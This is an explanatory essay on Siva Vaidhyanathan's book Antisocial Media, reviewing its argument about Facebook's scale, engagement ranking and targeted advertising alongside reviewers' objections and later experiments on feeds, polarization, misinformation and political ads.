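# Siva Vaidhyanathan's Antisocial Media on Facebook, algorithmic curation and democracy

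## What the book argues

*Antisocial Media: How Facebook Disconnects Us and Undermines Democracy* is a 2018 book by Siva Vaidhyanathan, a professor of media studies at the University of Virginia. *Antisocial Media* argues that Facebook, however pleasant for its users, damages public life in their countries. Vaidhyanathan had already criticized Google in *The Googlization of Everything* (2011). He took much of his way of asking questions from Neil Postman, an older colleague at New York University who had argued that television was turning public affairs into entertainment.

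Oxford University Press had planned to publish Vaidhyanathan's *Antisocial Media* in the autumn of 2018. In March, newspapers revealed that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and in April Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive. Oxford moved the book up to June. Its president told Publishers Weekly, in *OUP Moves Up Forthcoming Book on Facebook*, that the press had hesitated at first because a book years in the making might look "hastily assembled". An updated paperback came out on 15 October 2021, with a new chapter on the growing recognition of Facebook's power and the reaction against it. The main reviews date from 2018 and 2019, when Facebook had about 2.2 billion users.

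Facebook's News Feed is a scrolling column of posts from friends, groups, organisations and advertisers. There are far more posts than a person could read, so a recommender system, which is software that uses predictions from past behaviour, chooses and orders the items each user sees. Facebook's system tries to predict engagement, meaning the measurable reactions to a post, such as clicks, likes, comments and shares. In an interview for The Monkey Cage's *It's no accident that Facebook is so addictive* (2018), Vaidhyanathan called engagement a proxy for something close to happiness, which Facebook would like to maximize but nobody can count.

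### Seven machines

Each chapter treats Facebook as a different machine. Davies (2018) lists them in *Book Review* in this order: pleasure, surveillance, attention, benevolence, protest, politics and disinformation. The sequence moves roughly from what Facebook does to one person to what it does to a country.

In the chapter on pleasure, Vaidhyanathan compares Facebook to a casino. Small, unpredictable rewards (a like, a comment from an old friend) bring people back without fully satisfying them. He accepts that people get something real out of this. He thinks Facebook has been bad for everyone collectively but probably good for individuals on balance, since they would otherwise have quit. Sacasas (2018), in *How Facebook Deforms Us*, finds this debatable, and it is hard to disagree, because if Facebook works like a slot machine, continued use doesn't prove that people benefit.

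*The Surveillance Machine*, an extract from the second chapter, distinguishes three groups that watch Facebook users. Advertisers and political campaigns exploit what Facebook knows about its users, other users watch one another, and governments spy through false accounts or by breaking into the system. Vaidhyanathan concedes that commercial tracking by a single firm "seems almost harmless by itself". He sees concentration of power as the chief danger. No company except perhaps Google could compile comparable files on so many people, so serious competitors are unlikely to appear.

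Vaidhyanathan illustrates his argument about attention with the Ice Bucket Challenge of 2014, in which people tipped iced water over their heads on video and dared their friends to do the same or give money for research on ALS, a fatal nerve disease. Donations reached $98.2 million, compared with $2.7 million the year before, according to the chapter summary by Motta, Shukla and colleagues, in *Antisocial Media*. Vaidhyanathan objects that no video explained what the charity would do with the money, and that a catchy stunt is a poor way to choose which disease to fund.

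The "Benevolence" in the chapter title is ironic. The chapter covers Free Basics, a scheme that gave people in poorer countries free access to a few services, including Facebook. India's telecoms regulator blocked it in 2016 for violating net neutrality, the principle that carriers should treat all traffic alike. The protest chapter criticizes what Vaidhyanathan calls techno-narcissism, the Western habit of crediting Western products for other people's uprisings. According to Kalpokas in *Book Review*, Vaidhyanathan argues that protesters used Facebook because everybody was already on it, and that they would have used another medium if it had been dominant. The last two "machine" chapters cover the 2016 American election and the trade in disinformation, false or misleading material that people spread on purpose. A line from those chapters, quoted by a reviewer for Inside Higher Ed, sums up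 the book's position on blame: "Facebook does not favor hatred. But hatred favors Facebook."

### The argument in four premises

Underneath the machines lies a fairly compact argument.

1. Facebook is too large to govern. Neither staff nor software can supervise what billions of people post.
2. Its ranking favours the posts with the strongest emotional pull, because those posts collect the most engagement.
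3. Its advertising system is cheap, precise and hidden from public view, which suits propagandists. It also draws away the advertising revenue that journalism lives on, local journalism especially.
4. Democracy needs both motivation and deliberation, and Facebook serves motivation while harming deliberation.

Vaidhyanathan concludes that the harm is built into Facebook. He writes that "the problem with Facebook is Facebook", which is also the title of his introduction.

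The points about scale, ranking and advertising closely follow a 2018 interview with ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog on competition and special interests, in which Vaidhyanathan named them as the company's three main problems. His point about democracy rests on a distinction between motivation and deliberation. Motivation means moving people to act, by finding those who agree, coordinating them and getting them into the street or the polling station. Deliberation means reasoning together about what to do, which requires places where opponents can argue and norms that keep them respecting the process when they lose. Vaidhyanathan said on the radio station WJCT that Facebook works well for motivation, whether the aim is to occupy a park near Wall Street or to incite genocide against the Rohingya, the Muslim minority in Myanmar. It works badly for deliberation because it amplifies emotional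 content and, as he told Lofthouse (2018) for *The Coming War Over Social Media*, strips away the cues readers would normally use to judge where a story came from.

Without the premise that democracy needs deliberation as well as motivation, Vaidhyanathan's complaints about scale, ranking and advertising would only describe an unpleasant product. The premise makes them a claim about democracy, which a list of admirable Facebook campaigns can't refute because those campaigns are motivation too. It is also the premise that depends most on a prior view of politics. Vaidhyanathan's standard is the ideal of public conversation about policy that he associates with Thomas Jefferson and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Someone who thinks democracy is mainly a contest between organised groups, settled by counting votes, would accept his description of Facebook and be less alarmed by it.

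Vaidhyanathan argues that Facebook's problems are built in because they come from the parts that work: the huge membership, high engagement and well-aimed advertisements that the company set out to achieve. He does not think that anyone at the company wanted these problems. He takes Zuckerberg to be sincere, and told ProMarket that Facebook "was designed for a better species than ours". In another 2018 interview, Publishers Weekly's *Why the Problem with Facebook Is Facebook*, he said that almost every problem Facebook had was a function of its success.

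This argument has a gap, though, because engineers can change a ranking formula without closing the company. The harm is built in only if something stops them from changing it enough, and in Vaidhyanathan's account that obstacle is money. Facebook earns its revenue from attention and records of behaviour, and its managers have a duty to shareholders. Even Zuckerberg, he says, could not voluntarily switch Facebook off or break it up without violating that duty. The conclusion is therefore as much about a type of business as about software, which matters for the reviewers' main objection.

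### Is Facebook too large to govern?

Vaidhyanathan's most concrete argument is about Facebook's scale. He starts by comparing it with newspapers. A newspaper is small enough for a group of editors to look over everything it prints in a day, and its market value depends on how well they do so. He estimates that Facebook became too big to manage at about one billion users.

Vaidhyanathan then considers what filtering Facebook's posts would involve. Almost 200 languages were active on the platform in 2018. To filter posts automatically, the company would need machine learning systems that understood each language and the context of each culture, which he calls impossible. To filter them by hand, it would have to find, keep and protect human screeners in every country, including some whose work would go against the interests of "very nasty governments". Staff would also have to move from one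 emergency to another. They might filter neo-Nazi propaganda in Germany one month and worry about Ireland's abortion referendum soon after, then face hundreds of American congressional and state races at once.

Vaidhyanathan's hardest case is Myanmar, where Facebook said it was hurrying to find Burmese speakers to look for propaganda against the Rohingya. But he says most of the country's Buddhist majority supported the persecution. He asks whether the company was supposed to hire dissidents whom the government already mistrusted, and who would write the software if it preferred to use that instead.

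The argument about machine learning was based on the technology of 2018 and has aged badly, because a single language model can now read many languages and take in far more context than Facebook's filters could then. The claim that Facebook can't hire enough people is plausible, but Vaidhyanathan doesn't estimate how many it would need or what they would cost, which is an important omission when the company is so profitable. The Myanmar argument holds up much better, because improving the software doesn't settle whose standards it should apply.

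Vaidhyanathan says Facebook's leaders work in many places about which they "know nothing", and growth kept adding such places. That seems right, but it is a criticism of Facebook's distance from those places, which is somewhat different from the charge that it is too big. A small Burmese network with a few million members would still face the same majority and the same generals, but it would know the language well.

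Facebook's size alone does not show that it does harm. A telephone network is also too large for anyone to supervise, but few people think it threatens democracy. The premise about scale supports the claim that if Facebook spreads harmful material, the company can't reliably correct the problem afterwards. Whether Facebook spreads more of this material than people would have spread anyway depends on the premises about ranking and advertising.

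### What reviewers made of it

Reviews of the book were enthusiastic. Jacob Weisberg, in The New York Review of Books, placed it in the tradition of Postman, who argued that modern societies have more to fear from distraction than from censorship. Weisberg thought Vaidhyanathan "especially good on the details" of how Facebook had helped Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. John Naughton's review for the *Observer*, which Gulf News also ran as *An excellent critique of Facebook*, compares the company to Frankenstein's monster. Naughton puts even more weight on the business model than Vaidhyanathan does. He argues that fake news and hate speech keep engagement high and engagement brings in money, so the damage to society results from the business model working as designed.

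Academic readers were more divided. Forestal (2019) reviewed *Antisocial Media* for *Perspectives on Politics*, a journal of the American Political Science Association. Kalpokas admired the book but thought it lacked a theory to connect its chapters. He also thought it accepted Zuckerberg's good intentions too readily, which ruled out from the start the possibility that some of the harm was more than a side effect.

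The most substantial criticism came from Gorwa (2019), in *The Last of the Unicorns*. Gorwa objects that the book attributes too much to one company. Vaidhyanathan presents Facebook as complicit in the rise of nationalists on several continents, and blames it for parents who refuse vaccines and for the general decay of intellectual culture. He says much less about the governments that declined to regulate, the American foreign policy that promoted these companies abroad, or the market pressures that would have pushed any firm in the same direction. Gorwa also objects that the book leaves readers thinking the evidence is settled, when researchers were still debating whether filter bubbles (feeds narrowed by algorithmic predictions to views the user already holds) meaningfully exist, whether social media "addiction" is a sound idea, and whether Russian interference changed anything in 2016.

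Hsu (2019), in *Siva Vaidhyanathan, Antisocial Media*, is blunter, arguing that the book criticizes Facebook incessantly while it "absolves others of blame", and that it relies more on assertions of harm than on evidence. Hsu points out that hate speech and propaganda flourished long before the internet, and that the technology that spreads falsehoods also makes them easier to check. The historical point weakens the book's argument less than it seems to, because Hsu adds that Facebook "simply gave those weapons a larger platform", and that larger platform is a good part of what Vaidhyanathan is complaining about.

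The book has a defence against the charge that it blames one company. Vaidhyanathan expressly rejects technological determinism, the view that technologies come first and that social and mental changes follow from them. He disagrees here with Postman, who in his words "did not convert me to the faith". Sacasas, who is much more sympathetic to determinism, reads him as treating Facebook as one important component in a large set of mutually reinforcing social, political and technological trends. The protest chapter applies the same caution to the Arab Spring. Weisberg notes that the book describes Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google as sharing Facebook's ambition to run people's lives, with Facebook merely the closest to achieving it. Outside the book, Vaidhyanathan has gone further. He complained to ProMarket about the foreign policy that Gorwa found missing from the book, and in *Making Sense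 of the Facebook Menace* (The New Republic, January 2021) he called Facebook "a major—but hardly the only—contributing factor".

This answers Gorwa only in part, because the disclaimers are more general than the accusations. A reader will probably remember the section called "How Facebook Made Trump President" better than the earlier caution that revolutions have many causes. Still, the argument doesn't need the stronger claims, since all four premises could be true even if Facebook was only one cause among several.

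A statement of modesty cannot answer the objection about evidence, because whether emotional posts gain from the ranking and whether the advertisements change votes are questions of fact. Vaidhyanathan seems to accept this. He told ProMarket that he "could not be happier" if very smart people could show him that his diagnosis was "way off".

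## Ranking posts by engagement and its effect on public debate

Facebook launched the News Feed on the night of 5 September 2006. To spot changes before then, users had to visit each friend's profile and try to remember what had been there before (Fortune, 2016). The News Feed put everybody's changes in one column. According to Quartz's *Facebook can thank haters for the success of its news feed*, almost 10 per cent of users threatened to leave or boycott the site, and "I hate news feed" became the site's top group. The engineers considered shutting the feature down, but kept it because engagement had doubled.

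Alexis Madrigal (2018) retells the story in *Were We Destined to Live in Facebook's World?*, an Atlantic interview with Vaidhyanathan. Madrigal thinks Facebook learned from the episode that it could ignore what users said and watch what they did. That lesson was poorly supported even then, because hundreds of thousands of people protested by joining Facebook groups, which is itself activity on Facebook. Some of the doubling was therefore probably due to the protest.

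Antisocial Media applies the same worry to individual posts. Its second premise is that ranking favours posts that provoke strong emotion. A count of reactions doesn't distinguish anger from interest.

### How a post gets its score

For each post that could appear in a user's feed, Facebook's system predicts the chance that this particular user will like it, comment on it or share it. In an earlier article, *What Facebook Did to American Democracy* (2017), Madrigal reported that about two thousand kinds of data went into these predictions, and that Facebook valued a share above a comment and a comment above a like. The system multiplies each chance by a weight and adds the results:

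score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + (weight of a share × chance of a share)

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. The real formula has more terms, but three are enough to show the problem. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score with weights 1, 5, 5 | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 |
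|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| False post about vaccines | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

The user is five times as likely to like the puppy post as the false one, and the puppy post ranks first when likes, comments and shares have equal weight. The two posts tie when comments and shares each count for two likes, and any higher weight puts the false post first. With a weight of 5 on comments, the false post earns 0.40 from comments alone and ranks well ahead.

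The formula does not account for the content of comments. In his interview with The Monkey Cage, Vaidhyanathan used the same example to argue that "you just amplify the crazy." He said a false post about vaccines would draw hundreds of comments, most of them disputing it, and those comments would carry it into more feeds.

Vaidhyanathan's arithmetic is right, but his example doesn't show how often this happens, because the predictions differ from user to user. Someone who never argues about vaccines has a low predicted chance of commenting and will probably see the puppy post. The ranking also depends on the weights, which Facebook chooses.

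### The 2018 change and the leaked documents

In early 2018 Facebook announced that it would show people more posts from close friends and family to increase what it called "meaningful social interactions". ZNetwork's *Can We Be Saved From Facebook?* treats the change as part of a sharp turnaround by a company that had scoffed at the idea that it influenced the election. Outsiders learned how Facebook weighted different interactions in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to The Wall Street Journal. The Journal reported that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment or reshare thirty, with multipliers for how close the two people were. If comments and shares both counted for thirty, the invented puppy photo would score 0.80 and the false post 3.04.

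The documents also included complaints from European political parties, which had told Facebook that the new ranking was pushing them towards more negative campaigning. Parties have an incentive to blame others for their own negative campaigning, so these complaints are at most suggestive. The Washington Post, which worked from the same documents, reported stronger evidence about the "angry" emoji. Facebook at first counted it as five likes, then cut its weight in steps to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then got less misinformation and less disturbing content, and that their activity did not fall.

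So Facebook could change the formula and improve the feed with no visible downside, which would be surprising if the harm were built in. But according to an April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg would not extend a related fix to all posts if it meant a material loss of interactions. That fits Vaidhyanathan's account of the company's motives rather well.

### What people see

Ranking posts by engagement might change what people see, how they feel about political opponents, or what they believe. *Antisocial Media* treats these claims as though evidence for one supported the others. Later experiments found different results for each.

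The evidence that engagement ranking affects public debate is strongest for what people see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had picked for that user, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in shuffled order. The ranked tweets expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of the ratings' ordinary spread). Among political tweets, the ranked ones were angrier by 0.75 standard deviations, a large difference.

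When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like those shown, users rated the political tweets that Twitter's ranking chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Overall, though, they slightly preferred the ranked tweets. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and the study made the comparison at only one point in time.

The main evidence on Facebook itself comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta, its parent company, around the 2020 American election. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave a random group of users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left the rest with the normal ranking. The experiment covered about 23,000 people on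 Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram from October through December, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023).

People used the chronological feed less. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that participants with the normal ranking spent 73 per cent more time per day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent only 37 per cent more. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that the chronological feed also cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half, which supports Vaidhyanathan. But it raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Facebook's ranking in late 2020 therefore seems to have made the feed less civil but more reliable.

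Researchers disagree about whether the ranking also made the feed more reliable in ordinary times. Facebook had introduced emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that these measures had cut the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds by about a quarter during the experiment. Participants with the normal ranking were therefore seeing less untrustworthy news than usual. This is a fair objection, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result. Without the cut, the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content would have been about a third higher, which is still well below the chronological feed's.

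A chronological feed is also an odd proxy for a Facebook without engagement ranking. One expert in Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* points out that people joined groups and followed pages expecting the results to be sorted. Without sorting, the most frequent posters dominate the feed. Findings from 2020 are already partly out of date because Facebook has kept changing its algorithm. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) covers one such change.

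Averages can also hide heavy exposure among a minority of users. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), a study led by Olivier Bergeron-Boutin, used data from all active American adults on the two platforms. Sources that repeatedly published falsehoods supplied only 1.1 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw. But 23 per cent of users received nearly 80 per cent of the material, according to University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). For the most exposed 2.5 per cent, nearly six million accounts, these sources supplied about 60 per cent of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

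Vaidhyanathan had made a similar point to Madrigal. Zuckerberg first answered critics after the 2016 election by calling the bad material a very small portion of the total. Vaidhyanathan said this was true but missed the point. The concentration helps Vaidhyanathan's case, but it also raises the question of who put the material there. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed the research on misinformation and concluded that the people who see most of it are a narrow fringe with strong motives to look for it. They reject the view that algorithms are largely responsible.

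### How people feel about opponents

Affective polarization is dislike of people in the opposing political camp, as distinct from disagreement over policy. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

In the 2020 Facebook experiments, neither three months of a chronological feed nor the removal of all reshared posts significantly changed affective polarization. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) ran a more targeted experiment with 23,377 users, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For three months, they reduced the visibility of content from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics. Such sources fell from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent of what people saw, but affective polarization did not measurably change. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard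 deviations or more on any of their eight main measures of attitudes.

Feelings towards the other party did change when researchers altered how many hostile political posts people saw. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each user's feed to a language model, which flagged political posts that had at least four of eight features, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down for some users and added more of them for others, for a week. Those who saw fewer became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. *Science* published the work in 2025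 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

Piccardi and colleagues estimate that a change of two degrees on a hundred-degree scale equals about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. They don't know how long the effect lasts. The changes in anger and sadness that users reported while scrolling had disappeared by the final survey.

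The most likely reason this worked when the Facebook experiments failed is that it changed people's feeds more. In the control group of Nyhan and colleagues, only about 3 per cent of what people saw was uncivil, so halving it would change very little. The flagged posts on X made up 10.6 per cent of the average feed, and the extension cut people's exposure to them by 91 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two teams defined hostility differently.

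The experiment on X supports the view that hostile posts make people more hostile. It gives less support to the claim that engagement ranking puts those posts in people's feeds, because the flagged posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones. Political posts overall drew more engagement than other posts, however, so a ranking that favours political posts would also promote the hostile ones.

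Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the longest of these tests in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They used a browser extension to try five alternative rankings on 9,386 people across Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. One moved up posts that showed compassion or reasoning and moved down insults and moral outrage. Another added news from credible outlets of varied politics. Pooled, the five rankings lowered affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. The effect is real but small enough to be compatible with the null results from Facebook.

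The alternative rankings reduced Facebook use by 0.37 minutes per person per day, while use of X rose by 0.32 minutes, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a platform to adopt them. But users also reported slightly worse experiences, and the rankings did not affect their empathy for opponents or their support for partisan violence. The experiment covered only desktop computers, though most people use social media on their phones.

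All these experiments changed the feeds of some thousands of people, while politicians, journalists and the participants' friends kept writing for the old ranking. If European parties did campaign more negatively after 2018, voters would have seen the result on television as well as on Facebook, whichever group of an experiment they were in. Comparing the groups would miss that effect, which matters because Vaidhyanathan's book is about public debate as a whole. His claim could still be true, but the experiments don't provide evidence for it.

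### What people believe

Beliefs were as hard to change on Facebook as feelings. Nyhan and colleagues also measured belief in false claims, which did not change. The experiment led by Bergeron-Boutin cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70 per cent over several months, again with no measurable effect on attitudes.

An experiment on X had a different result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Those in this group who switched to the algorithm became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of opinions about policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the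 criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off did not change the opinions of people who had been using it, which may explain the null results in other studies. Neither switch changed affective polarization.

The researchers traced the difference to the accounts people followed. X's algorithm promoted conservative activists, and users who began following them kept doing so afterwards. If Facebook works in a similar way, an experiment that turned its ranking off in 2020 came years too late to capture this effect, because the ranking had already influenced which pages and groups people followed. This is the best reason not to conclude from the Facebook results that ranking is harmless. But it is still conjecture about Facebook, and the people who had chosen the chronological feed on X may have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not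 measure. A drift to the right on a platform that Elon Musk owned also differs from the effect Vaidhyanathan describes, which concerns emotion rather than a particular party.

Paying people to leave Facebook avoids the problem of leftover follows. A deactivation experiment in 2018 reduced political polarization, mainly on policy issues, with no clear effect on dislike of the other party. In 2020, researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and paid 27 per cent of them to stay off for the six weeks before the election, while the others stayed off for one week. Deactivating Facebook lowered reported support for Trump, but Gauthier and colleagues note that the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Neither result can be attributed to the ranking, because people who quit Facebook also lose their friends' posts, the news and the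 advertisements.

Facebook users may also lose some information without the platform or its reshared posts. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a field experiment that found both effects, and removing reshared posts from people's feeds in 2020 left them knowing less about the news. These findings complicate Vaidhyanathan's argument that Facebook damages deliberation, since informed people are better able to deliberate.

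### Are there filter bubbles?

Gorwa thought the book was too certain about filter bubbles, and the data now available partly support both views. Nyhan and colleagues found that the median American Facebook user got 50.4 per cent of their content from like-minded sources and only 14.7 per cent from sources on the other side politically. But only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and political posts made up 6.9 per cent of what the median user saw.

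People mostly have like-minded friends, so even an unranked feed would be lopsided. Ranking seems to make Facebook's feed more lopsided, because the chronological feed showed people more content from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. On X, ranking partly had the opposite effect, as conservative posts made up 9.3 per cent of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds and 5.4 per cent in their chronological ones.

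The filter-bubble claim therefore looks mostly wrong about the cause, and exaggerated about the extent for all but a minority of users. Milli and colleagues also built a timeline from the tweets that users said they wanted, choosing ten for each user from a pool of about twenty. It was less angry than Twitter's own timeline but contained fewer tweets from the other side. It mostly removed attacks on the user's own side, which the engagement ranking had been showing them, and kept the tweets attacking the user's opponents.

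## Targeted advertising, disinformation and the book's remedies

Facebook ranks unpaid posts and also sells advertising space in the feed. The third premise of *Antisocial Media* is that this advertising system suits propagandists.

### How Facebook sells an audience

Surveillance advertising targets people using records of their behaviour on and off the platform. Vaidhyanathan lists the data Facebook collects on its own platform, including users' biographical details, the text of their posts, their interactions with one another and the location of their phones. Apps that connect to Facebook, such as Spotify, supply more. He told ProMarket that the company also tracks people across most other websites and buys consumer data from brokers.

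Advertisers on Facebook can choose an audience by age, location or interest, or upload their own list of people. With a tool called Custom Audiences, a campaign can upload a voter register, for example. Facebook matches the list to accounts, and the campaign decides which of those people should see which message. Facebook can also look for a "lookalike" audience of users who resemble the people on the list.

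An auction sets the price. In simplified form, Facebook compares advertisements like this:

value of one showing = bid per click × predicted chance of a click

In an invented example, one advertisement has a 4 per cent chance of a click and another has a 1 per cent chance. To be worth $10 per thousand showings, the first needs a bid of 25 cents per click and the second needs a bid of $1. An advertisement that provokes people therefore costs less per response, much as a provocative post benefits from engagement ranking.

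The book's main example is Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. According to Weisberg's review in The New York Review of Books, Trump's digital operation was far less sophisticated than Hillary Clinton's, so it relied heavily on Facebook employees who worked inside the campaign as advisers. Clinton's campaign turned down a similar offer. Trump's team uploaded Republican voter lists to Custom Audiences and sent "dark posts", which only the chosen recipients see, to groups as small as twenty people. It also used Democratic lists to discourage voting, for example by telling Haitian-Americans in South Florida that Bill Clinton had done too little for Haiti.

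Weisberg adds that Facebook charged Trump a small fraction of Clinton's prices because his messages drew a lot of engagement. This is doubtful as stated, because in February 2018 Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook executive, published a chart in which Trump's campaign paid slightly more than Clinton's per thousand ad impressions on most days. The two claims may conflict less than they seem to, since a provocative ad can cost the same per impression but much less per click.

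Vaidhyanathan doubts Cambridge Analytica's claim that it could work out voters' personalities from data, including data a quiz app had collected from Facebook users and their friends, and fit political messages to each personality type. In an extract from the book on Scroll.in, he says the firm "sells snake oil". He also points out that nobody stole the data, since Facebook's policy until 2015 let app developers take records of users' friends. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign had used the same kind of data and was widely admired for it.

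Vaidhyanathan seems to have been right about the profiles. The firm's executives admitted that the Trump campaign had not used them, according to Fortune's *Cambridge Analytica wasn't quite what it claimed to be* (2018). Aleksandr Kogan, the researcher who gathered the data, later said the profiles were never good, as AEI, a Washington think tank, recounts. Still, another article in The New York Review of Books counts the firm's database of 220 million Americans among the three that the campaign relied on.

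Vaidhyanathan worries that Facebook now does the targeting itself, and does it better. A campaign that can send each group a message about its own grievance has less reason to offer a general programme. Opponents and journalists can't answer a message they never see. He told The Monkey Cage that political communication now happens in massive amounts "without oversight or an opportunity to respond". This complaint applies even if the advertisements don't change votes, because a claim that nobody can rebut is bad for deliberation.

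The complaint is somewhat weaker now, though, because in 2018 Facebook opened a public library of political advertisements that shows who paid for each one and roughly how much. The library doesn't show which voters an advertiser had on its list, and it omits advertisements that neither the buyer nor Facebook has labelled political.

Another part of the premise is that Facebook took the advertising revenue that newspapers depended on. The timing counts against this. By the Pew Research Center's estimates, American newspapers' advertising revenue peaked at about $49 billion in 2005 and had roughly halved by 2012, when Facebook's worldwide revenue was about $5 billion. Facebook didn't start the collapse, though it probably made a recovery harder.

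### Do the advertisements work?

After the 2016 election, Facebook's security chief, Alex Stamos, found nearly 3,000 advertisements, worth nearly $100,000, that probably came from accounts in Russia. The main buyer was the Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government. Kim (2018), in *Russian Groups Interfered in Elections with Sophisticated Digital Campaign Strategies*, analysed 3,519 of the agency's Facebook and Instagram advertisements, which a congressional committee had released. The agency had built a network of fake groups across several platforms and used it to inflame divisive issues and discourage voting.

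A companion analysis by Kim (2018) tracks the advertisements aimed at Black users. Between February and July 2016, the agency ran about twice as many apparently non-political advertisements as political ones, perhaps to find and recruit an audience. The political messages came later. In October it showed people interested in African-American history an advertisement about a record-breaking afro, and five days before the election it urged a similar audience to vote for Jill Stein, the Green candidate.

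Facebook estimated that 126 million users could have seen Russian content over two years, mostly in unpaid posts. This figure measures reach and is weak evidence of influence. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) compared the Twitter feeds of 1,496 Americans with their answers to surveys before and after the 2016 election. One per cent of the respondents accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to Russian accounts. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

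Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian posts on Twitter and changes in people's votes. They estimated a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a range from 1.15 points away to 0.78 points towards him. The study is observational, so it can't establish cause. It also fits Facebook poorly in one respect, because the Twitter posts mostly reached people who already supported Trump, whereas many of the Facebook advertisements went to Black users, whom the agency wanted to keep from voting for Clinton.

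Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) reported a more alarming result about Facebook advertising in the same election. Their paper, *Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout*, examines advertisements that discouraged voting, some of them Russian. According to On Wisconsin, more than 10,000 people installed software that recorded every advertisement they saw for six weeks, and the researchers then checked state voting records. People who had seen the discouraging advertisements were about 1.9 percentage points less likely to vote. In battleground states, non-white users saw four times as many of these advertisements as their white neighbours, according to UW–Madison's *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*. Fabio Giglietto's summary of the paper puts the fall in turnout at about 17 per cent for the most precisely targeted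 groups.

This study is also observational, which is a serious problem here because advertisers aim such messages at people they expect to waver, some of whom would not have voted anyway. The researchers estimate that the advertisements stopped as many as 4.7 million people from voting, according to The Badger Herald. That is 1.9 per cent of all American adults, so the researchers seem to have assumed that practically every adult saw one of the advertisements.

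Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, tested ordinary political advertising in an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The study came from the same collaboration with Meta as the 2020 feed studies. For the six weeks before the election, Meta removed all political advertisements from the feeds of a random group on each platform. For another group on Facebook, it removed only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as voter lists. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, trust in the election, participation, opinions of Trump or votes. For most of the attitudes, the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations.

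One reason may be that campaigns weren't mainly trying to persuade. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week, but the presidential ones went mostly to each party's own supporters. Of those, 46 per cent asked for donations and 26 per cent tried to persuade. Undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than decided ones. About 62 per cent of political advertising on Facebook used data that the campaigns had supplied, so Vaidhyanathan was right that this kind of targeting is central. Most of it was less narrowly targeted than he suggests, at least by age and sex.

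The results are less conclusive about votes than about attitudes. Allcott and colleagues estimate that seeing all the advertisements shifted the balance by 2 votes per hundred users towards the users' own party, with a range from slightly below zero to 4.2. They can't rule out a gain of 30 votes per $1,000 spent, five times what an earlier study estimated for television. In official voting records, the effect on turnout could be anywhere from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 1.3, which is consistent with the fall that Kim and colleagues reported.

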